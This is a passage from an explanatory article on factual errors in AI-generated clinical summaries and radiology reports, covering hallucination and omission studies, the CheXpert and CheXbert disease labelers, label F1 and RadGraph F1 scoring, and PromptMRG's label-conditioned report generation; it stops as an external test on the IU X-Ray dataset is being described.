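# Factual correctness in generated clinical summaries: conditioning on disease labels, and why correctness is hard to guarantee

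## Clinical summaries and the ways they go wrong

A clinical summary condenses what clinicians have seen, measured and decided about a patient into a short text for whoever treats that patient next. Examples include a radiologist's report on an X-ray, the discharge summary that follows a hospital stay, and the note a doctor files after a visit. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write. Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting one word after another, now draft many of these documents. Epic, a vendor of health-record software, offers chart summaries inside its product, and doctors at Stanford can ask questions about a patient's whole record through a system called ChatEHR.

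The drafts read well but are sometimes wrong. One remedy is to have a program predict which diseases the patient has and have the language model write from that list. Whether this can work depends on which errors the models make and what counts as wrong.

### Four tasks and their sources

The source is the material a model writes from. In image-to-report generation, the source is an image, often a chest X-ray, and the output is a full radiology report. The model has no text to condense, so it has to recognize what the image shows and describe it. In a related task, the source is text written by a radiologist. Radiologists divide a report into findings, which describe the image organ by organ, and an impression, which gives the conclusion in a line or two. The model writes the impression from the findings.

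A discharge summary draws on a far larger source. The facts are scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, as *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* points out, and a single clinician often has to collect them. The summary's main narrative section, the hospital course, describes what happened during the stay. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital stays whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, nearly 600 per stay.

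The source for a visit note is a conversation. An "ambient scribe" records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note, often in the SOAP format (subjective complaints, objective findings, assessment, plan). The review *For the record* notes that transcription only has to match the spoken words, whereas choosing what belongs in the record takes judgment. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts a test consultation from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues. The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then settled on a wrist brace, but the scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

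### Source, reference and truth

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman has pneumonia in her right lung, but a resident types "left lower lobe pneumonia" into the admission note, and colleagues copy the phrase into every later note. The physician who writes her discharge summary has looked at the X-ray and writes "right". Researchers use this human-written summary as the reference with which they compare a generated one. A model that reads only the notes and writes "left" is faithful to its source, but it contradicts the reference and is wrong about the patient. If the model wrote "right", it would match the reference and be correct, but nothing in its source would support it.

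Suppose the notes also record a mild anemia that the physician left out of the reference summary. A draft that mentions the anemia is faithful to the notes and true, but the anemia counts as extra content when the draft is compared with the reference.

Real reference summaries have such faults. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, asked physicians to compare model summaries with human ones. One physician found that a human-written problem list included a urinary tract infection that did not belong there, and commented that the human "is hallucinating". Automatic scores usually measure agreement with a reference, while clinicians who check a draft against the chart measure its faithfulness to the chart. Both methods show whether a summary matches the patient's true condition only to the extent that the reference or chart is right.

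A hallucination is a statement in the generated text that the source contradicts or does not support. An omission is medically important content in the source that the summary leaves out. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used "hallucination" more narrowly, only for unsupported additions, and called contradictions "inaccuracies". Their reviewers found a contradiction in a summary that reported a bedside eye-movement test as positive when the physician had recorded it as negative. Another summary added follow-up visits with rheumatology and neurology that were not in the note. The omissions included the concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

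A summary can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence in it is correct. Stanford University describes a generated summary that included a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug as a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally think the infection was still being treated. One physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later saw no risk in it.

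### Why fluent text can be false

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to make each next word of its training texts more probable, given the source and the words so far. In symbols, it minimizes

−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, source),

where wₜ is the word at position t. The sum gives every word the same weight, so the "no" in "no pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) counts for as much as a "the". Stock phrases also pay. Radiologists write "no pleural effusion" so often that the phrase is a good bet before the model has taken anything from the image. Fluency is evidence that the model has learned how clinicians write. It carries no information about whether a sentence fits this patient.

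In the emergency department study, the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, along with some medical words. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 not to add information that wasn't in the note, but it filled blanks with likely words such as "headache". This was the most frequent kind of hallucination they found, with 15 cases. In one, the summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Frequent terms also cause errors in radiology. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% gave the wrong vessel as reopened. The paper attributes these errors to how often such reports repeat these terms.

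The usual automatic scores barely drop when a summary contains an error of this kind. BLEU measures what share of the generated text's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE measures how many of the reference's words or word sequences appear in the generated text. Deleting one "no" from an otherwise perfect copy of a 100-word report still leaves BLEU at about 0.97 out of 1 and single-word ROUGE above 0.99. In contrast, "both lungs are fully expanded, with clear pleural spaces" scores close to zero against "there is no evidence of pneumothorax or pleural effusion" because they share only one word, although a radiologist would consider them nearly equivalent. (A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung.) When Van Veen and colleagues compared such scores with physicians' judgments of the same summaries, the correlations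 were only about 0.2.

### How often models err

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarized the physician's note from every visit, typically about 800 words, and two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note. They found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained an addition, 10% a contradiction and 47% an omission, while a third had no errors. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 64%, 36% and 50%, and a tenth had no errors. Most of GPT-4's errors looked harmless. A senior physician scored their potential for harm at 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, but rated three as possibly causing permanent harm or worse.

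The other much-cited figures are far lower and come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote visit notes from 25 mock primary care consultations, under 18 set-ups of prompts and processing steps. Two doctors reviewed each of the 450 notes sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly omitted. The doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, against 17% of the omissions. Three in ten hallucinations were negations, a "no" where the conversation had a "yes" or the reverse.

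Much of the gap between 1.47% and 42% arises because the first rate is per sentence and the second is per document. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, and errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence. The true share was probably lower, because the errors clustered in certain set-ups.

The number of hallucinations also depends on the method, even when the model and transcripts stay the same. In one of the 18 set-ups, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, even though extracting the facts first sounds safer. The best of the set-ups that used a fixed output structure produced three. A weaker model can do far worse. *CuraView* (2026) reports that an automatic detector flagged 45 of 154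 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries by Meditron-7B, a small open medical model. No physician confirmed those flags, so the figure is rough.

Measured error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In the preprint of the emergency study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2024) noted that many additions were sensible standard advice, such as when to return to the hospital. Not counting these or the filled-in blanks as errors raised the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries from 33% to 47%. In a company paper, *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) scored the notes from 100 consultations twice with a judge model, a language model that decides whether the source supports a statement. The average hallucination rate was 35% when the judge accepted only what someone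 had explicitly said. It fell to 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators found, when the judge also accepted reasonable medical inference.

Matching averages do not show that the judge and the annotators objected to the same statements. The looser rule also allows a diagnosis of probable peptic ulcer that the doctor never voiced, if the patient described burning stomach pain and took antacids. That diagnosis may be reasonable, but the doctor may have had a different one in mind. Given all these choices, the wide range of published hallucination rates is unsurprising. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives the range as 1.47% to 61.6%.

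### Newer systems

Both 2025 studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Publications from 2026 cover later systems, mostly in daily clinical use. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, sampled the summaries that clinicians requested from ChatEHR. Stanford University reports on a ten-week trial of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafted hospital courses every night with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors trying out a commercial scribe to rate the notes it drafted for them. Lin and colleagues searched hospital courses only for omissions.

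| Study | Sample | Who judged | Contradictions and additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries, late 2025 | Automatic checker | 1.60 contradictions and 0.73 additions per summary | – |
| Stanford University | 100 hospital courses, 2025 | Treating physicians | Inaccuracies in 20% of summaries, hallucinations in 2% | In 25% of summaries |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 visit notes, 2024 | Treating physicians | Hallucinations in 11.5% of notes, misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3% | In 18% of notes |
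| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital courses by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians, with candidates from a detector | – | 5.6 per summary |

Outright invention seems to have become rarer, at least in summaries of hospital courses, and the remaining errors often distort something real. In an earlier ChatEHR sample, Shah and colleagues mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, and actions credited to the wrong person. Serious errors still occur. In the scribe trial, 5.3% of notes contained an error that the treating doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

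Omissions are harder to count. The two studies of hospital courses used the same model, yet physicians in the MedAgentBrief trial reported omissions in a quarter of the summaries, while Lin and colleagues counted more than five per summary on average. The patients and prompts differed, but so did the way omissions were identified. The physicians in the trial gave feedback in the course of their work. Lin's reviewers had the complete notes and a list of sentences that looked important but were not covered by the summary, and an omission counted if either reviewer confirmed it. A reader who does not already know a missing fact has to search the notes to find it, because nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. Lin and colleagues also cite a clinician review of 147 generated chart summaries that found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

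### Comparison with physicians

Error counts alone are not enough to conclude that people write better summaries than models do. In the 2023 study by Van Veen and colleagues, ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology findings, patients' questions and progress notes with human-written ones. They preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases and the human's in 19%, and rated the two equal in 45%. No physician rated a human-written radiology summary as more correct than GPT-4's. The source texts were short, and GPT-4's prompt included worked examples.

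The advantage shrinks or reverses when the source is a whole hospital stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared edited drafts for 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Senior physicians found the drafts that began as model output more complete but more prone to invented content. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found similar correctness across 292 pairs of model and physician summaries at a Dutch hospital, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers who did not know the source of each summary had no overall preference, although the model's summaries contained 2.91 errors on average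 and the physicians' 1.82.

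## How a report is turned into disease labels and scored

Physicians need time to check a draft, and word-overlap scores barely change when a "no" is missing. Researchers who generate chest X-ray reports therefore compare diagnoses as well as words. They run a labeler, a program that extracts disease labels from a report, on both the draft and the reference, and measure how well the labels agree. They also use labelers to produce training data for programs that predict diseases from images, so a labeler's mistakes can affect both what a system learns and how researchers grade it.

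### Fourteen categories and four states

The usual list of findings comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports, and the team chose 14 categories that were common and clinically relevant. The percentages below are the shares of 187,641 examinations that the team's labeler marked positive or uncertain.

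| Category | Meaning | Positive | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | No abnormality | 8.9% | – |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Widened heart or central chest | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| Lung opacity | Any area of lung that looks too white | 49.4% | 2.3% |
| Lung lesion | Nodule or mass | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue | 26.1% | 6.2% |
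| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Pneumonia | Lung infection | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Atelectasis | Collapse of part of a lung | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Pneumothorax | Air around the lung | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid around the lung | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Pleural other | Other changes in the lung's lining | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Fracture | Broken bone | 3.9% | 0.3% |
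| Support devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers | 56.4% | 0.5% |

Each category is labelled positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, except "no finding", which is either positive or not mentioned. The uncertain label matters because radiologists often hedge. The review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) cites expressions of uncertainty in 35% of radiology reports. For pneumonia and consolidation, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones.

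### The rule-based labeler

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) used two phrases from real reports to compare labelers. The first, "pneumonia is completely resolved", negates pneumonia without using the word "no". The second, "The possibility of supervening consolidation would be impossible to exclude", expresses uncertainty.

In the first of its three stages, the CheXpert labeler searches the report, normally the impression section, for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. It finds "pneumonia" in one phrase and "consolidation" in the other.

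The second stage classifies each mention with rules about the grammar of the sentence. The rules run in three rounds: some hedges first, then negations, then the remaining hedges. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The order matters for a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", because a negation rule matches "exclude" and would mark the pneumothorax as negative if the rule for "cannot exclude" didn't run first. The two example phrases match no rule in any round, so the labeler wrongly marks both pneumonia and consolidation as positive.

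The third stage merges all mentions of a category into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. The report on the resolved pneumonia also contains the words "No acute pneumonia", but they don't correct the error, because one positive mention is enough to make the category positive.

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeler on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses labels or assigns false ones. The labeler's average F1 across the categories was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for negations and 0.77 for uncertainty.

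The labeler's errors remain in the public data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts reviewed 120 CheXpert images, and at least one of them disputed the label on 70. In 64 of these cases, the original report matched the expert's reading, which suggests that the labeler had extracted the wrong label from the report.

### CheXbert

CheXbert replaces the rules with BERT, a neural network that converts the whole report into a list of numbers. Fourteen small classifiers then use these numbers to predict the state of one category each. The network has to learn from examples, instead of a written rule, how "resolved" changes the meaning of "pneumonia".

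Expert labels existed for only 1,000 reports, too few to cover the many ways radiologists phrase things. Smit and colleagues therefore first trained the network to reproduce the CheXpert labeler's output on about 190,000 reports. They then trained it on the expert-labeled reports, along with copies machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording.

A version that had only the first step did better than the rules in some cases. For example, it recognized the misspelling "cariomegaly", which the rules missed. But it still marked the resolved pneumonia and the possible consolidation as positive. The final CheXbert labeled the pneumonia negative and the consolidation uncertain, as the radiologist had.

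The test set consisted of 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital dataset that CheXbert was not trained on. CheXbert scored 0.798, the CheXpert labeler 0.743 and a radiologist 0.805. The radiologist's score measures agreement between two radiologists, because a second radiologist's labels were treated as correct. CheXbert's score varied by category, from 0.94 for atelectasis to 0.53 for "pleural other". So by 2020 a labeler could match a radiologist's reading of a report on common findings, but it was much less reliable on some rare ones.

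### Labeling with large language models

A large language model can label reports from written instructions, without hand-made rules. Running one on hundreds of thousands of reports is slow and expensive, so some researchers use it to teach a smaller network. Wong and Tanaka (2025), in *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models*, had a language model label more than 200,000 reports and trained a small network on those labels. Against expert labels for 500 reports, the small network reached an average F1 of 0.912 over 13 findings. This is not directly comparable with CheXbert's 0.798, because that score covers 14 categories and weights the positive, negative and uncertain states by how often they occur. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used the same approach to extend the list of labels to 76 kinds of abnormality.

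Labels from newer models also agree well with existing labels on other kinds of scan. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, ran GPT-5.4 on 24,434 chest CT reports. Its labels matched the dataset's in 96.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.884, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 100 reports that radiologists labeled by hand, a majority vote of several language models came closer to the radiologists' labels than any single model or the dataset's own labels did.

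*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) acknowledges that no one compared its two labelers with clinicians' judgments. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) still uses CheXbert to score its drafts, alongside a newer labeler with 55 labels.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the reference is positive for cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, and the draft is positive for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and pneumonia. Two labels match, so there are two true positives (TP). Pneumonia is a false positive (FP) and edema a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of the draft's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that the draft contains:

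precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2/3

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/3

F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4/6 = 2/3.

Label F1 is this score applied to the labels of a draft and its reference. Findings that are positive in neither text don't enter the formula, so the many diseases a draft correctly leaves out don't raise its score.

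With more than one report, there are three common ways to average scores. For example, a second patient's reference and draft might both be positive for pleural effusion only.

- The micro average pools all the counts before computing F1. There are now three true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so F1 is 6/8, or 0.75.
- The macro average computes F1 for each finding across all reports and then takes the mean. Cardiomegaly and effusion score 1, while edema and pneumonia score 0. The mean over these four is 0.50.
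- The per-report average, also known as example-based, computes F1 for each report and then takes the mean. The two reports score 2/3 and 1, which gives 0.83.

Common findings dominate the micro average. In the macro average, a rare finding such as a fracture counts as much as an effusion. The per-report average needs a rule for pairs in which neither text has a positive label, because the formula then gives 0/0. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) gave such pairs a score of 1.

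### Why published scores often cannot be compared

F1 requires a yes or no for each finding, so researchers must decide whether to count "uncertain" as positive or negative. Suppose pneumonia was labeled uncertain in the first patient's reference instead of being left out. If uncertain counts as negative, the draft's F1 stays at 2/3. If it counts as positive, the draft's pneumonia becomes a match and F1 rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

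In the Stanford data, counting uncertain labels as positive raises the share of examinations labeled positive for pneumonia from 2.4% to 10.8%. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) treats the two ways of counting as different targets and analyzes them separately.

Neither choice is right for every finding. Irvin and colleagues suspected that "possible atelectasis" usually means the radiologist thinks atelectasis is present. Radiologists also often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both findings uncertain. When a panel looked at the images, it often found atelectasis but not consolidation.

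The score also depends on which findings are counted. Many papers score only atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. One reason, given in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020), is that many of the other nine categories are rare and labelers extract them less reliably. Pneumonia is not among the five, so in the original example the draft's false pneumonia would not be counted, and F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 even though the draft is unchanged.

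Tanida, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*, scored their model under two earlier conventions so that they could compare it with others. The model scored 0.547 on the micro average over five findings, with uncertain counted as positive, and 0.447 on the per-report average over all 14, with uncertain counted as not positive. Its micro average over all 14 was 0.498, and the paper's results for each finding give a macro average of only about 0.305. An older model in the same comparison also scored 0.447, but on the five-finding micro average, where the new model is ten points ahead.

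Papers still differ in which average they report. *RadPhi-3* (2024) reports a micro average over 14 findings, while *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a macro average. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) released a shared software package that standardizes how such metrics are computed. This removes differences in code, but a label F1 is still hard to interpret unless the paper states which average it uses, which findings it includes and how it treats uncertainty.

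### Labels from reports and labels from images

Even a perfect labeler recovers only what the radiologist wrote. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 examinations. Five radiologists labeled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote was the ground truth. Another radiologist labeled the reports' impression sections without seeing the images. The average F1 between the two sets over eight categories ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels were counted.

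Some of the gap comes from the labeling instructions. The person who labeled the reports marked only the most specific finding, so an enlarged heart did not also count as an enlarged cardiomediastinum. For that category, 223 of the 500 images were labeled positive while their reports were labeled negative. Other differences reflect how radiologists work. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. They also see earlier images, so a report may mention "decreased pulmonary edema" when so little fluid remains that someone who sees only the new image would call it normal.

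Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, where the same two consultant radiologists labeled 650 images and, separately, the 650 matching reports. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Of the findings that were positive on the image, 59% were negative according to the report labels. Of the findings that were positive according to the report labels, 40% were negative on the image.

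The radiologists agreed closely when labeling the reports, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 for four common findings. Agreement between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22 to 0.55. Consolidation had the highest agreement between report readers but the lowest between report and image, so consistent report labels do not prove that a finding is visible in the image.

Image labels are also an imperfect standard. The two radiologists had no patient history and often disagreed about the images, with a kappa of 0.15 for atelectasis. Report labels also depend on which section the labeler reads. In a second set of examinations, from MIMIC-CXR, labels from the findings and the impression of the same report had an average kappa of only 0.31.

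Jain and colleagues tried to close the gap with VisualCheXbert, a labeler that reads a report and predicts what a radiologist would mark on the image. They trained it on the output of an image classifier. Its labels agreed with the image labels better than the radiologist's report labels did, with an average F1 that was 0.12 to 0.21 higher. The largest gains were for findings that the reports did not mention. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, VisualCheXbert had an F1 of 0.73 when scored against the image labels, while CheXbert had at most 0.23 (*Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, 2021).

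Such a labeler is useful for training image classifiers but is a poor choice for grading a draft, because it can assign the draft a finding that the text never mentions. CheXbert is better for grading, although a high score still shows only that the draft agrees with the reference.

### RadGraph F1

Label F1 does not measure details such as the side of the body or the size of a finding. RadGraph F1 includes some of them by comparing small networks of words. *RadGraph* (2021) introduced the scheme with 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. An entity is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation records that an observation is located at a body part, that one observation suggests another, or that one entity modifies another of the same type.

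A program extracts these networks from the draft and the reference. Two entities match if they have the same words and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and connect the same entities in the same direction. The score for a pair of reports is the mean of two F1 values:

RadGraph F1 = ½ (F1 for entities + F1 for relations).

If the reference has "small left pleural effusion" and the draft has "small right pleural effusion", a simple parse gives each phrase four entities, one per word, and three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", the effusion is located at "pleural", and "left" or "right" modifies "pleural". Three of the four entities match, for an F1 of 0.75, and two of the three relations match, for an F1 of 0.67. Their average, the RadGraph F1, is 0.71, whereas label F1 is 1.

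RadGraph F1 depends on its extraction program, just as label F1 depends on the labeler. The original program reached an F1 of 0.82 for relations on Boston reports and 0.73 on Stanford ones. Papers also use the name "RadGraph F1" for more than one formula. *RadPhi-3* and *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* both report a "partial" variant, so RadGraph scores from different papers need to be compared as carefully as label F1 scores.

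## How predicted labels steer the generated text

Label F1 is computed after a model has written a draft. In label conditioning, a classifier predicts the same labels from the image, and the generator receives them before it starts to write. The case for this rests on a test in *PromptMRG* by Jin, Che and colleagues (2023). They trained an ordinary image classifier on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, and compared its label F1 with that of five report generators from 2023. The five generators scored between 0.311 and 0.447, and the classifier beat most of them by a wide margin.

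The result is less surprising given that a classifier is trained on the same labels used to compute label F1, whereas a generator is trained only to predict words. Still, the images evidently contained diagnostic information that was missing from the generated text.

### Classification as a side task and as an input

Many earlier report generators included a disease classifier. The classifier and the decoder, which writes the report, share an image encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers called features. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in the disease predictions, so its features become better at separating diseased from healthy images. The decoder uses these features but never receives the predictions.

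Training a model to classify benefits its generated text indirectly and can have a drawback. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (Guo, Tahir and colleagues, 2024), a review of 112 papers, notes that this training may strip some encoders' features of the fine detail that a description needs. In *LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), adding a 14-category classifier as a side task to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text as input, raised its macro-averaged label F1 from 0.274 to 0.275.

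Label conditioning adds the predicted labels to the decoder's input, so a positive label for edema can directly raise the probability of the word "edema".

### PromptMRG step by step

PromptMRG first passes the X-ray through an image encoder, which divides it into a grid of 49 patches and represents each patch with 2,048 numbers. It then averages these numbers across all patches to summarize the whole image.

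A separate network, trained beforehand to match X-rays with reports, then searches the training data for the 21 reports that best fit the image. The system condenses them into a short list of numbers and appends it to the image summary. Jin and colleagues compare this to a radiologist looking up past cases when in doubt. Only the classifier uses the retrieved reports, so the decoder cannot copy sentences about another patient from them.

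For each image, the classifier labels 18 findings as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. CheXbert supplied the training labels for the usual 14 categories. Jin and colleagues noticed that the reports covered more than these, so they used Vicuna-13B, a general language model, to label four more: the aorta, the bones and spine, the diaphragm and the lung volume.

Next, the system turns the decisions into symbols that the decoder can process like words. The decoder's vocabulary gains four artificial words, one for each state, and 18 of them stand in a fixed order before the report. The position identifies the finding and the symbol gives its state. The decoder, a version of BERT, then produces the report one word at a time:

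rₜ = f(X, d₁, …, d₁₈, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is the next word, X the set of image patches, d₁ to d₁₈ the state symbols, and r₁ to rₜ₋₁ the words so far. The patches remain necessary. A symbol can convey that there is an effusion, but the size and side of the effusion have to come from the image.

The whole system trains at once on a combined loss:

L = L_text + λ · L_class.

L_text is the usual next-word loss, with the state symbols included in the inputs. L_class penalizes wrong disease states. λ balances the two losses, and Jin and colleagues set it to 4. Values of λ from 0.2 to 12 changed label F1 by at most 1.2 points.

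### The adjustment for rare findings

A classifier that sees few fractures can do well in training by almost never predicting one. A text decoder offers no easy way to correct this, because it handles words and has no separate setting for each disease. The classifier does, so PromptMRG makes the correction there. For a finding that is truly positive, the classification loss becomes

−log [ π·exp(s₁) / (π·exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)) ],

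where s₁ is the classifier's score for "positive" and the others are its scores for the three remaining states. The factor π is small for rare findings. It shrinks the positive score during training, so the classifier has to raise that score further to compensate.

If all four scores are equal, the loss is 1.39 without π, 2.14 with π = 0.4 (a common finding), and 4.11 with π = 0.05 (a rare one). The loss therefore penalizes the classifier more for missing a rare finding than for missing a common one.

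Some common findings are also hard to recognize, so frequency alone is a poor guide to which findings need a stronger correction. PromptMRG therefore initially sets π to the finding's frequency in the training data. After every pass through the data, it replaces π with the classifier's average prediction score for that finding on a separate validation set. A low average indicates that the classifier has not yet learned the finding well, and it makes the correction stronger.

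### True labels in training, predicted labels in use

During training, the 18 symbols show the true states, meaning those extracted from the radiologist's report that the decoder is learning to reproduce. When the system writes about a new patient, no such report exists, so the symbols show the classifier's predictions instead. Rahman and Farias (2026) describe this switch for their extension of PromptMRG in *Diagnosis-Conditioned Spatial Gating and Decoder-Level Supervised Contrastive Learning for Radiology Report Generation*.

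Training on true labels lets the decoder learn how to express each disease state in words without noise from classifier errors. But because these labels match the target text in every training example, apart from labeling errors, the decoder has little reason to learn to check them against the image. When it is later given predicted labels, it will tend to describe the classifier's mistakes as fluently as its correct predictions.

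### What the prompts contribute

Jin and colleagues added the components step by step and scored each version on the 3,858 test images of MIMIC-CXR. Label F1 here is the per-report average over 14 findings.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Label F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 0.430 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.116 |
| State symbols for 14 findings | 0.487 | 0.461 | 0.444 | 0.106 |
| State symbols for 18 findings | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0.106 |
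| 18 findings and retrieval | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.464 | 0.108 |
| 18 findings and rare-finding adjustment | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.111 |
| Full system | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.112 |

The prompts for the 14 findings account for 0.074 of the 0.106 total gain. They improved recall more than precision, so much of the benefit came from findings that the unprompted model had left out. The full system also scored higher than the region-guided model of Tanida and colleagues, which reached 0.447 on a different split of the data.

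BLEU-4 fell slightly with prompts. To find out why, Jin and colleagues counted how often the drafts contained the ten most frequent stock phrases in the training reports. The model without prompts used them about twice as often. Such phrases increase word overlap in a long report regardless of what the patient has, so BLEU-4 probably fell partly because the prompted model used fewer of them.

The adjustment for rare findings had a larger effect than the table shows. It raised F1 by about 8 points on average across seven rare findings, and by more than 12 for pneumonia and "pleural other", while F1 for lung opacity fell slightly. The macro average rose from 0.319 to 0.381, but the per-report average rose only from 0.464 to 0.476 because common findings dominate it.

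Jin and colleagues also tried other ways of passing the diagnosis to the decoder. Compared with no prompt, the state symbols raised label F1 by 8.1 points, plain text such as "Pneumonia: Positive;" raised it by 7.6, and coding the states as numbers in a single list raised it by 6.4. Passing on the features from just before the classifier's decision lowered label F1 by 1.3 points. These features contain everything the classifier uses, but the decoder apparently could not work out the diagnosis from them.

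Some of the state symbols' advantage over image features in this comparison could come from cleaner training rather than from their explicit form. The symbols can encode the true labels during training, but image features have no "true" version.

The decoder's attention weights give more direct evidence that it uses the symbols. These weights indicate how much the decoder draws on each part of the input when it writes the next word. When it wrote certain disease words, the symbol for the corresponding disease had a much larger weight than the other symbols.

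In one of the paper's examples, the model without prompts reported pneumonia and pleural effusions that were not in the reference, and missed the enlarged heart. PromptMRG correctly reported the enlarged heart, the edema and the atelectasis, and its only wrong label was an effusion. But it wrote that there was "no relevant change" since the previous X-ray, although the radiologist had described a nasogastric tube placed in the two hours between the images. None of the 18 labels records change over time, so a perfect classifier would not have prevented this error.

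### A different hospital

Jin and colleagues then tested the Boston-trained model, without further training, on IU X-Ray, a dataset from Indiana University's hospital network. The usual test split contains only two positive examples each of consolidation and pneumonia, so they used the whole dataset. They treated each image separately and removed 80% of the normal images to bring their share to 10%, close to the 8% in the Boston data.

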